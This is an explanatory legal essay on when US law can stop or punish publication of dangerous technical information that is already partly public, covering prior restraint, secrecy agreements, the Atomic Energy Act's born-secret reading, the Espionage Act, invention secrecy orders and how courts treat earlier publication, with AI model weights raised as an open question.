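# When the law can stop publication of dangerous technical information that is already partly public

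## The kinds of restriction and what "already public" can mean

Governments try to keep some technical knowledge secret because it could help others do great harm. The design of nuclear weapons is the best-known example, and methods for breaking into computer systems raise the same worry. The secrecy is seldom complete, because scientists publish related results, officials release old files, employees leak information, and outsiders work things out for themselves. When someone proposes to publish more and a government objects, the legal question is whom it can lawfully stop from publishing what, once some of the material is public.

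Most court rulings on this question come from the United States, where the First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about nuclear weapons, though the order lapsed once the same information appeared elsewhere. The outcome depends partly on how dangerous the material is, but it also depends heavily on which legal tool the government uses, whether the publisher had agreed to keep the information secret, and what "public" means.

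### Four ways to restrict publication

The most direct tool is a court order before publication, either an injunction or a temporary restraining order, which lasts only until the judge can hear the matter properly. Such an order is the classic prior restraint. Kennedy's *Prior Restraints on Speech* (2022) quotes the Supreme Court's 1993 definition of that term: "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications when issued in advance". Anyone who defies the order by publishing risks punishment for contempt of court. American judges presume heavily against these orders, even when their purpose is respectable. During the retrial of the former executive Frank Quattrone, the trial judge forbade the press to publish jurors' names that had already come out in open court, in order to protect the proceedings. Judge Sotomayor, writing for the appeals court, held that the ban violated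 the First Amendment.

Under a licence requirement, publication is unlawful until an official approves it. England controlled its printing presses this way until 1695, according to *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a legal commentary on the website of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. The American rule against prior restraint grew out of the fight against that system, and in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) four dissenting justices thought the rule should apply only to official licensing. The majority saw no real difference between a licence and an injunction, because a newspaper under a permanent court order would have to clear its future issues with the judge to stay out of trouble. According to FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment*, the Supreme Court has nonetheless accepted licensing for films if the government carries the burden of proof in court, any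 restraint before a ruling is brief, and a judge reviews the decision promptly.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI directs agencies to build a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before any other organisation gets them, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order also cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). A developer that declines to take part therefore does not break a licensing rule by releasing its model.

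With punishment after publication, the material comes out first and the publisher then faces a criminal trial or a claim for damages. Chief Justice Hughes called this the appropriate remedy for abuses of press freedom in *Near*, and the preference for it has lasted. Critics of the distinction argue, with some reason, that the threat of prison can keep an article out of print as effectively as an injunction, but the threat works only if a statute covers the publication. Mulligan and Elsea, in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023), a survey for the US Congress, found no single law against every unauthorised disclosure of protected government information. Prosecutors instead use a patchwork of statutes, and the charge depends on what the information was, who disclosed it to whom, and with what intention.

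The last kind of restriction is a duty of secrecy that a person accepts by contract or by taking a job. A government or an employer can enforce it before or after publication. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to publish nothing about the agency without its prior approval. He later published a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Court still held that Snepp had breached his duty by skipping the review, regardless of what the book contained. It gave the government his profits from the book and left in force an order that he submit future writings for review. Justice Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a book without secrets in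 it could not have harmed the confidentiality that the promise was meant to protect.

### Insiders and outsiders

If Snepp had been a historian who interviewed CIA officers, the government could not have sued him for breaking a promise. Here, an insider is someone who has accepted a duty of secrecy towards whoever wants the information kept secret, and an outsider is anyone else. The same person can be both. For example, an engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a technology company is an insider towards the company but an outsider towards the government, unless the engineer has also agreed to keep the government's information secret.

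Two cases about illegally recorded telephone calls show why the difference matters. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected people who disclosed a recording on a matter of public concern but had played no part in the interception, even though a federal statute forbade the disclosure. In the second case, a Florida couple used a police scanner in 1996 to record a conference call among Republican leaders. They gave the tape to James McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House Ethics Committee, and he let two reporters hear it. John Boehner, a congressman who had been on the call, sued under the same statute and won. In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), the appeals court held that people who accept positions of trust with a duty of confidentiality have no First Amendment right to disclose what that duty covers. A committee rule had imposed such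 a duty on McDermott.

Four of the nine judges in that case dissented, and a fifth, Judge Griffith, wrote that he too would have found the disclosure protected under *Bartnicki* if the committee rule had not existed, so McDermott lost because of the office he held. Randolph also wrote that *Bartnicki* gives no general right to publish whatever one has lawfully obtained, and he listed grand jurors, tax officials, lawyers holding clients' confidences and video rental shops among those who may not.

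Outsiders have strong protection but no guaranteed immunity. According to Mulligan and Elsea, as of May 2023 the United States had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving and publishing leaked information. But it had charged other recipients, including two lobbyists and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Many of the relevant offences apply to anyone.

An agency also cannot simply require outsiders to accept restrictions. In 2025 the Pentagon required news organisations to pledge not to gather information, classified or not, unless officials had authorised its release. A federal judge blocked the policy in March 2026 in a suit by *The New York Times*, as KIOS's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026) reported, and the Pentagon said it would appeal. The pledge would have given reporters a building pass, not the job and access to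 secrets that came with Snepp's promise.

### Four senses of "public"

When lawyers argue over whether information is already public, they may mean how far it has spread or who let it out.

Information can be public to different degrees, depending on how widely it has spread. A person can obtain a report held by one university library with some effort, while a diagram on the front page of every news site has already circulated widely. Trade secret law distinguishes between these cases. A trade secret is business or technical information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not have it. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers formulas, methods, programs and compilations, whether on paper or in a computer. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret*, information is not protected if it is "generally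 known" or if others could readily ascertain it by proper means. Information that takes serious labour to uncover can therefore remain a trade secret, although nobody may forbid a competitor to do that work.

The other pair of senses, leaked and officially released, concerns who let the information out, and it matters most for government secrets. Information is classified when the US government owns it, controls it or has had it produced, and an authorised official has labelled it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. President Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO, the office that oversees classification, published *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The order does not cover findings that a private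 laboratory makes on its own account, although a separate, broader statute covers nuclear weapons information.

Under Obama's order, information stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure "of identical or similar information", so an official may have to keep protecting a document that the public has already read. An official release is a decision by someone with the authority to make it, often the agency that classified the information (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A release is also hard to undo. The agency head must approve reclassification in writing, document by document, and can do so only if the agency can reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it.

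A document can be leaked and widely known but still classified, so the outcome may depend on which sense of "public" the relevant rule uses. When he left the CIA, Snepp signed a second agreement, which covered anything about intelligence that "has not been made public by CIA". Under that wording, a newspaper report would not have freed him to repeat its contents. The Espionage Act, the main US statute on defence secrets, is less clear. Theresa Squillacote and Kurt Stand, who challenged their convictions under the espionage laws, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether information in the public domain still "relates to the national defense" if the government did not itself release it (the second question in FAS's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

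### How American courts decide

A federal case starts in a district court, where one judge presides and the court establishes the facts. The losing side can appeal to the court of appeals for its region, known as a circuit. Three judges normally hear the appeal, and occasionally the full court rehears it. The Supreme Court is above the circuits and chooses most of the cases it hears. *Boehner v. McDermott* moved between these courts for nearly a decade. The appeals court ruled in 1999, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside after deciding *Bartnicki*. The district court then awarded Boehner $60,000 in damages plus legal fees. An appeals panel upheld the award two to one in 2006, and the full court then threw out the panel's decision but upheld the award on different grounds.

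A court's level determines who has to follow its rulings. Every American court must follow the Supreme Court on questions of federal law. A circuit's decision binds the district courts beneath it and its own later panels, but other circuits may disagree. A district judge's ruling binds the parties, and other judges follow it only if they find it persuasive. The 1979 order against *The Progressive* came from a district court and no higher court reviewed it, so no other court has to follow it, despite its fame.

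Judges generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the restriction is necessary to promote a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so. National security counts as a compelling interest almost by definition, so the dispute is usually over whether the restriction is necessary, and Mulligan and Elsea note that the feared damage must be more than speculative. Judges apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech without targeting its content. In the usual version of this test, the law must be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and leave people other good ways to communicate.

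A content-neutral law can still be unconstitutional. In *Bartnicki* the Supreme Court classed the wiretap statute as content-neutral because it singled out conversations by their illegal source, but held that it could not be used to punish the disclosure in that case. Earlier publication weakens the government's position under both standards, because a ban on repeating what anyone can already read does little for security. A prior restraint also faces a separate, heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional.

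### Code and model weights

All this assumes that the material counts as speech, a question lawyers call First Amendment coverage. This is easy to decide for a magazine article but harder for a computer file.

A computer program is a set of instructions. Source code is the program as people write it, in words and symbols that other programmers can read and learn from. Object code is the same program translated into the ones and zeros that a machine runs, which hardly anyone can read directly.

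AI models like those behind today's chatbots are built differently. Programmers write fairly short source code that sets the architecture, meaning the pattern of calculations the model will perform, but they do not write out the information the model can provide. That comes from training, in which a computer processes enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's output. A person who opened the file of weights would learn almost nothing from reading it, but the weights and the architecture together make up the working model.

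Many companies keep their model weights on their own machines and let customers send in questions. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The developer can later take the file off its website, but it can't retrieve copies people have already made.

### The questions in order

A dispute over partly public information raises these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does any law reach this publisher and this information?
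2. Is the information already public, in the sense which that law uses?
3. If each part is public, can the combination still be secret?
4. What must the government prove before a court will stop publication?
5. If publication goes ahead, can the state punish the publisher for what readers might do with the instructions?
6. Does publishing require an export licence?
7. Does the answer change when the publication is a file that a machine can run?
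8. Would a court in Europe, Britain or China see the matter differently?
9. What do the answers mean for a paper on dangerous AI capabilities, for model weights that a developer has not yet released, and for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded?

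## Finding a law that reaches the publisher

Most American secrecy rules, including President Obama's executive order on classification, bind people who work for the government or under contract to it. A president cannot create a crime by executive order, so the government normally needs an act of Congress that covers outsiders before it can stop or punish them.

The Pentagon Papers case shows that the lack of a statute can matter. In 1971 the government relied on the Espionage Act, which provides for prison but not for injunctions, and on the President's own responsibility for defence and foreign affairs. Justice White, joined by Justice Stewart, was confident that publication would do substantial damage to the public interest, but he voted for the newspapers and stressed that Congress had not expressly authorised injunctions in such cases. Justice Marshall noted that Congress had refused,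 in 1917 and again in 1957, to pass laws giving the executive much of the power it now claimed. He thought the courts should not grant a power that Congress had withheld. These opinions leave room for a different result where Congress has legislated, as it has on nuclear weapons.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The current Act defines Restricted Data (42 U.S.C. § 2014(y)) as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. "Design" includes research data as well as blueprints, and research includes theoretical analysis, so a calculation on paper can qualify. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

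Under Section 2162 of the U.S. Code, the Department of Energy, which inherited the job from the Atomic Energy Commission, must release data that it finds can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense has to agree, and if the two departments disagree, the President decides.

A leak does not automatically declassify nuclear data or other government secrets. But under the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Management of Restricted Data*, officials will consider declassifying nuclear data if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Meanwhile, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm whether a published account is accurate.

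The main offence is in section 2274 of the U.S. Code. It applies to "whoever" has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates it to anyone else, so it covers an amateur who worked out a weapon design alone as well as an engineer who stole one. The prosecution must also prove the person's state of mind. A person who intends to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation, can go to prison for life. A person who has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. "Any foreign nation" includes allies, so helping a friendly country's weapons programme would count.

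Insiders can commit an offence without expecting any harm. Section 2277 of the U.S. Code covers officials, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees, including many who have left those positions. They break the law if they knowingly pass on Restricted Data when they have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient has no authority to receive it. But the penalty is much lighter, with a fine of up to $12,500 and no prison term.

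Section 2280 of the U.S. Code gives the government statutory authority to seek an injunction, which it lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. If the department judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, and the court may grant one if the department proves this. The same power covers every violation of the Act, including those that don't involve speech, and Congress wrote no special test for publications. A publisher could therefore argue that section 2280 is not the "express and appropriately limited" authorisation that White referred to.

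The government used these provisions together against *The Progressive*, whose article by Howard Morland described how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) called the existence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case. He found, in a single sentence on each point, that the Act was neither vague nor overbroad as applied to the magazine, and that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes printing an article.

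Both the word "communicates" and the state-of-mind requirement deserved more attention. A column in the New York Law Journal objected that national security statutes usually distinguish communicating from publishing, and that the government had already failed to equate the two in the Pentagon Papers case. On state of mind, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had told the court he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States. In their commentary *AI "Born Secret"?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren seems to have taken "reason to believe" as given once he was satisfied that the data could do harm. If they are right, the requirement protects hardly anyone, because a publisher's honest belief that the article will do good makes no difference.

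### The born secret reading

The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the Act. Lawyers derive it from the definition of Restricted Data, which includes "all data" on the subjects it lists, regardless of who produced the data or from what sources. Since data leave the category only when officials release them, a new idea about weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as someone has it, even if no official has heard of it. Ordinary classification, by contrast, starts with an official's decision.

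In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper. He used public information, but according to Zhang and Henderson, the government still classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

A narrower reading has some support. Section 2161 declares that the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy "should be permitted and encouraged", although it puts the common defence first. The Department of Energy has also been more cautious than the doctrine requires. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. The department must then announce in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that it has made such a decision, but the notice need not reveal any details. In the past,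 the department also let private researchers work openly on some new methods of separating isotopes until the methods showed a reasonable prospect of yielding useful quantities of nuclear material.

This procedure would be odd if private work were fully secret from the start. A physicist charged before the Secretary had decided anything would have a good argument that the department's own rules had left the information unclassified. Prosecutors could reply that section 2274 depends on the definition Congress wrote, which does not mention a decision by the Secretary.

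No appeals court has settled whether the First Amendment allows the government to enforce the born secret reading. Warren's order was a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of success. He also found that Morland's article contained concepts he could not locate in public sources, so he did not need to decide whether the Act can suppress data that are entirely public. The magazine appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, but the government dropped the case before the judges ruled. The court's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) contains only the case details and the word "dismissed". No later case has brought the question to an appeals court. That probably suits the government, since the statute can keep deterring publishers as long as no court has struck it down.

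### The Espionage Act

The Espionage Act of 1917 is the main statute covering military secrets outside the nuclear field. Its central provisions protect information "relating to the national defense", whether or not anyone has classified it. The Supreme Court read that phrase broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid a naval intelligence employee for the contents of reports on Japanese activities in the United States. He argued that the law would be too vague unless it was limited to the kinds of military places and equipment that Congress had listed. The Court disagreed and read the phrase to cover the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". The provisions used against Gorin required bad faith, and the Court relied on that requirement to limit the law's reach.

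A private paper on how to disable military computers might well relate to national defence in this broad sense. But the decided cases have mostly concerned information that came from inside the government, and a prosecutor who charged an independent researcher would be applying the law in a new way.

Section 793(e) of the federal criminal code is the provision that matters most to outsiders. It applies to people who have defence information without authorisation and wilfully communicate it to someone not entitled to receive it, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. If they pass on information rather than a document, prosecutors must also prove that they had reason to believe it "could be used" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. As worded, this is easier to prove than the Atomic Energy Act's requirement that the defendant have reason to believe the data "will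 be" used that way.

Judges have disagreed about whether a newspaper "communicates" information by printing it. Murray Gurfein, the trial judge who heard the *New York Times* case in 1971, thought it did not, because Congress had used "publish" in other parts of the Act and left it out here. White took the opposite view when the case reached the Supreme Court, and suggested that prosecutors might charge the newspapers even though the government could not get an injunction. The Court has never resolved the point. Section 798, which Congress added in 1950 to protect classified information about codes and communications intelligence, does expressly cover anyone who "publishes" that material.

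Prosecutors have only occasionally tried to prosecute people outside the government. In 1942 a grand jury refused to charge the *Chicago Tribune* over a story implying that the navy had read Japanese codes. When Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave secret satellite photographs to a British defence magazine in 1984, the government won a conviction against him but did not charge the magazine.

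The two lobbyists charged in 2005 had received secrets from officials and passed them on. Judge T. S. Ellis ruled in 2006 that the Act could constitutionally apply to them, but he required prosecutors to prove the lobbyists knew that the government was keeping the information secret and that disclosing it might harm the country. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. Julian Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information, so no appeals court ruled on his First Amendment defence either. Outsiders therefore face a real risk of prosecution, but they would have serious arguments that no higher court has yet rejected.

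### The Invention Secrecy Act

Private inventors who have never seen a government secret can come under a secrecy order by applying for a patent. The Patent Office screens applications for subjects that might affect national security and refers some of them to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order (USPTO, 2025, *Agency Information Collection Activities*). While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

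The orders differ in severity. The mildest kind allows wide use of the technical data but prevents disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another requires the inventor to treat the data as classified, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An order lasts for up to a year, but under the U.S. Code the commissioner must renew it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, so it can continue indefinitely, even in peacetime.

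An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift or loosen a secrecy order, but the defence agency makes the decision. The inventor can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and seek compensation. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order and settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of records from the Federation of American Scientists. Hansen (2026), a practising patent attorney, points out in the talk *Your patent sucks* that owners struggle to prove what an invention was worth if the order kept it off the market. Disclosing the invention in breach of the order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

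Hansen reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force in fiscal year 2025, the latest annual count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, gives 6,471 for the previous year, and the Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported 5,579 for 2015. Few of these orders affect true outsiders. Only 18 of the orders imposed in fiscal year 2025 were "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors in whose work the government has no property claim. In the previous year the Patent Office imposed 356 new orders, mostly for the Navy and Air Force, and none was a John Doe order.

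The Act also applies only when there is a patent application, so the commissioner cannot issue an order covering a paper that a researcher posts online without seeking a patent.

### The statutes compared

Apart from section 2277, every provision below can apply to someone who has never worked for the government.

| Provision | Information | In whose hands | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Is published information exempt? |
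|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 2274(a) | Restricted Data | Anyone's | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison; $100,000 fine | No, unless the government has declassified it |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 2274(b) | Restricted Data | Anyone's | Reason to believe it will be used in those ways | 10 years; $50,000 fine | No, unless the government has declassified it |
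| Atomic Energy Act, section 2275 (acquiring) | Restricted Data | Anyone's | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison; $100,000 fine | No, unless the government has declassified it |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 2277 | Restricted Data | Officials, armed forces, contractors, licensees | Knowing disclosure, with reason to believe it is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine | No, unless the government has declassified it |
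| Espionage Act, section 793(e) | Information relating to the national defence | Anyone who has it without authorisation | Wilful; for information not in a document, also reason to believe it could do harm or help a foreign nation | 10 years and a fine | Not in the text, but some courts require that the government has kept it secret |
| Section 798 | Classified information on codes and communications intelligence | Anyone's | Knowing and wilful | 10 years and a fine | Not in the text |
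| Invention Secrecy Act | An invention in a patent application under a secrecy order | Anyone who knows of the order | Wilful disclosure, knowing of the order | 2 years; $10,000 fine | Not in the text |

No US statute makes AI research secret from its creation. The born secret reading depends on a definition that covers only nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy. An AI paper can still come under one of these laws if, for instance, it contains nuclear weapons data, its author worked under a classified government contract, or its author applied for a patent. Export rules and a separate statute on bomb-making instructions may also apply, under their own conditions. But if a privately funded paper has none of these features, the government is in much the same position as in 1971, when it asked for an injunction that Congress had never authorised.

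## Deciding whether the information is already public

Most American secrecy statutes contain no exemption for published information, so judges have had to decide how much earlier publication matters. Their answers depend on who is speaking and how the information became public.

### Open sources and the Espionage Act

In *Gorin*, the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly and made a short remark, which later courts have built on, about published material. Gorin and the naval investigator who sold him the reports had warned that a broad reading could make it a crime to send a foreign government published figures on food production or raw materials. Justice Reed answered that the requirement of bad faith would protect people who did this. Where there was "no occasion for secrecy", as with reports that Congress or the military had published, a person could hardly have a reasonable intent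 to help a foreign government. This did not help Gorin, because his material came from naval intelligence files.

The Second Circuit turned the remark into a defence in *United States v. Heine* (1945). Heine, a naturalised American born in Germany, had spent years running car plants abroad. He returned to the United States in 1940 after Volkswagen asked him to gather information about the American car and aviation industries. He read magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues and trade journals, wrote to aircraft manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees, and questioned exhibit attendants at the New York World's Fair. His reports set out what kinds of planes the country was building and how many, where the factories were, and how many people worked in them. He posted them to addresses in New York and Lima, to be forwarded to Germany.

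Judge Learned Hand had no doubt that Heine was working for the German state, and upheld his conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent. But he reversed the espionage conviction. The statute punished people who helped any foreign nation, friendly or hostile, so if "national defense" covered everything useful in a war, an American could commit a crime by posting a railway map or a physics book to London. *Gorin* already allowed people to pass on what the armed services had published. Hand saw no rational difference between that and information which the services "have never thought it necessary to withhold at all". He thought it irrelevant to the espionage charge that Heine had misled some of his correspondents about why he wanted the information, or that he had sorted and condensed it, although other courts have sometimes treated a compilation as a secret in its own right.

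It helped Heine that anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same information, and that no public authority had asked the manufacturers to withhold it. Defendants in later cases stressed the first fact, while the Fourth Circuit, which hears many CIA and Pentagon cases because it covers Virginia and Maryland, emphasized the second. In *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), it approved a jury instruction that military information does not relate to the national defence if Congress or the Defense Department has made it public and it appears in sources lawfully open to everyone. The instruction also excluded information from open sources that the government had made no effort to guard.

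Samuel Morison's case shows how hard it is for someone who takes a secret document to argue that its contents were already public. According to the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Morison* (1988), he took satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk, cut off the secrecy markings and sent the pictures to *Jane's Defence Weekly*. A defence witness testified that they told the Soviets nothing new. The trial judge instructed the jury that prosecutors had to prove the government had closely held the photographs and that they were not available to the general public. The jury convicted Morison, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. Morison also wanted two reporters to testify that someone in the executive branch had leaked them the same information, but the judge would allow this only if they named their source, and they refused. A defendant who relies on an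 earlier leak may therefore have trouble proving that it happened.

Theresa Squillacote, who had access to classified documents through her government job, passed some of them to an FBI agent posing as a South African intelligence officer. She and her husband, Kurt Stand, asked the trial judge to instruct the jury that it could not convict if the information was lawfully accessible to anyone willing, in Hand's phrase, "to find, to sift, and to collate it". The judge refused and instead told the jury that published information falls outside the Act if the government itself has released it or has never tried to guard it.

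In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), the Fourth Circuit agreed with the trial judge. Its main reason was that an official document carries the government's "implicit stamp of correctness". A foreign power that has read a rumour about American weaknesses learns more when it sees the Pentagon's own estimate. The judges also feared that prosecutors would otherwise have to prove that nobody anywhere had speculated about any fact in the document. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

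*Heine* still protects a person who assembles facts that nobody tried to keep secret. *Squillacote* matters most to outsiders who reproduce a leaked classified document, because prosecutors in the Fourth Circuit can then argue that press coverage of its contents makes no difference. Its reasoning applies poorly to a private researcher's own calculations. Even if the results match something the government keeps secret, the paper carries no official confirmation, so a reader learns only what one outsider thinks.

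### Former officials

Courts treat people who have signed secrecy agreements more strictly than others. Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. In 1972 he offered an article about his experiences there to *Esquire* and six other publishers, and the government sued to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined.

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit upheld an order requiring Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing to the agency for review, but it limited what the agency could cut. The CIA had to respond within 30 days and could withhold approval only for classified information that had not entered the public domain through earlier disclosure. Chief Judge Haynsworth wrote that if someone had publicly disclosed a classified fact, Marchetti should have as much right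 as anyone else to repeat it. Rumour and speculation did not count as disclosure.

This left open whose disclosure would make information public. Marchetti went on to write a book with John Marks, a former State Department employee, and the CIA demanded 339 deletions. It later dropped about half of them. The authors and their publisher sued over the remaining 168, and offered magazine articles as proof that some of the material was already public. In the Fourth Circuit's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), Haynsworth held that, for these authors, information counted as public only if it had been officially disclosed.

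Haynsworth gave two reasons for this rule. First, readers discount reports from unnamed sources but believe a person who was in a position to know. Second, without the rule, a former official could leak a secret, wait for the article to appear, and then cite the article as permission to publish openly. Marks had declined five times to say whether he was the source for the articles, on the ground that he might incriminate himself. Haynsworth also applied the rule to authors who had leaked nothing, and he would not let them justify publishing a secret by saying they had heard it again after leaving the job. Outsiders could repeat what others had published, because their repetition did not make it more credible.

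Haynsworth conceded that a fact might become so widely known, and so generally believed, that confirmation would add nothing. But he left that judgement to a committee of officials because he thought judges would find it too hard to make, so the exception is of little use to an author in court. The press report *Federal Court Supports CIA on 1974 Knopf Book* describes a later suit over the deleted passages, in which the plaintiffs cited congressional hearings and news articles that placed an American listening post at Sidi Yahia in Morocco. Judge Gasch ruled that these did not amount to official declassification.

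After *Snepp*, an author who owes the CIA a review has to argue before publication that the facts are already public. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the CIA would have no reason to worry about information that really was unclassified or in the public domain. But the Court was concerned that former agents might decide this for themselves and get it wrong.

How the Court decided *Snepp* has drawn criticism. Just Security's *Prepublication Review Quicksand Foundation of Snepp* recounts that the justices ruled without oral argument and imposed the forfeiture of profits although the government had told them the lower court's contract remedy appeared sufficient. *Snepp* is still binding. In 2021, the Fourth Circuit still relied on *Knopf* when it rejected former officials' challenge to the review system in *Edgar v. Haines*.

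### Official acknowledgment

A similar question comes up when someone asks an agency for its records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request them, but it exempts classified material and intelligence sources from disclosure. An agency can no longer use those exemptions to withhold information it has officially acknowledged.

The usual test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990). As the D.C. Circuit (2021) has restated it, the person asking must point to an earlier disclosure that meets three conditions:

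1. It was as specific as the information requested.
2. It matches that information.
3. The information became public through "an official and documented disclosure".

The historian Alan Fitzgibbon was studying the 1956 disappearance in New York of Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo. The CIA found 551 relevant documents and released 21 in full. One dispute concerned the location of a former CIA station. A congressional committee had acknowledged the station's existence in 1975, and the trial judge ordered the CIA to release the information. The CIA objected that a report by Congress was not a release by the CIA and that the report covered a later period than Fitzgibbon's documents, and the appeals court ruled in the agency's favor.

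Even a statement by another part of the executive branch may not count as official disclosure. In *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that the CIA could refuse to confirm a relationship with Eduardo Frugone, although the government's personnel office had already acknowledged it. These rulings rest on the idea, which the D.C. Circuit (1990) quoted from one of its earlier cases, that when the press has speculated widely about a fact, official acknowledgment "might well be new information" and could do harm of its own.

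The Supreme Court considered the same idea in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison was in Poland, and a former Polish president had publicly acknowledged it. The US government had never confirmed the location, and it invoked the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it withhold evidence when disclosure would endanger national security.

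The Court sided with the government. The contractors' testimony would in effect be confirmation by the CIA, and foreign intelligence services might stop cooperating if they thought the agency would not keep its word. Justice Breyer quoted the Fourth Circuit's distinction between a reporter who guesses and an official who knows. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sotomayor, objected that the Court was treating as secret something the whole world already knew. The ruling kept evidence out of a legal proceeding but did not stop newspapers from naming Poland.

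Under the executive order on classified information, a leak does not declassify a document, so people with security clearances can break the rules by discussing something that anyone can read online. After WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office told federal employees not to use unclassified government computers to open documents marked as classified.

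### Outsiders with truthful information

The law for people who have made no promise of secrecy comes mainly from cases about naming crime victims and young offenders. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter learned the name of a murdered rape victim from court papers that officials let him inspect. After the station broadcast her name, her father sued it for invading the family's privacy. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish accurate reporting of information in public court records.

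*Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) extended protection to the publication of information obtained outside official records. Two West Virginia newspapers named a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate. Their reporters had heard about the shooting on a police radio and got the name by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. West Virginia's highest court blocked the prosecution of the newspapers, and the US Supreme Court upheld that ruling. It set out a general rule that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance unless the punishment serves an interest "of the highest order".

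In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department mistakenly left a report with a rape victim's full name in its press room, where signs warned that such names were not public. A trainee reporter copied the report, the newspaper printed the name, and a jury awarded the woman $100,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award. Justice Marshall reasoned that the government could have protected her better by not releasing the name, and that punishing a newspaper for repeating what officials have released does little to restore anyone's privacy. He added that such punishment would force editors to second-guess everything the authorities gave them.

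Marshall was careful not to hold that the Constitution always protects truthful publication. Keeping a workable weapon design from a hostile country could well be an interest of the highest order, and the rule would not protect a publisher who broke into a laboratory to get the design. An outsider can benefit from the rule even if the information is not already public. Earlier publication strengthens the outsider's case because the government then has to explain what punishment would still achieve.

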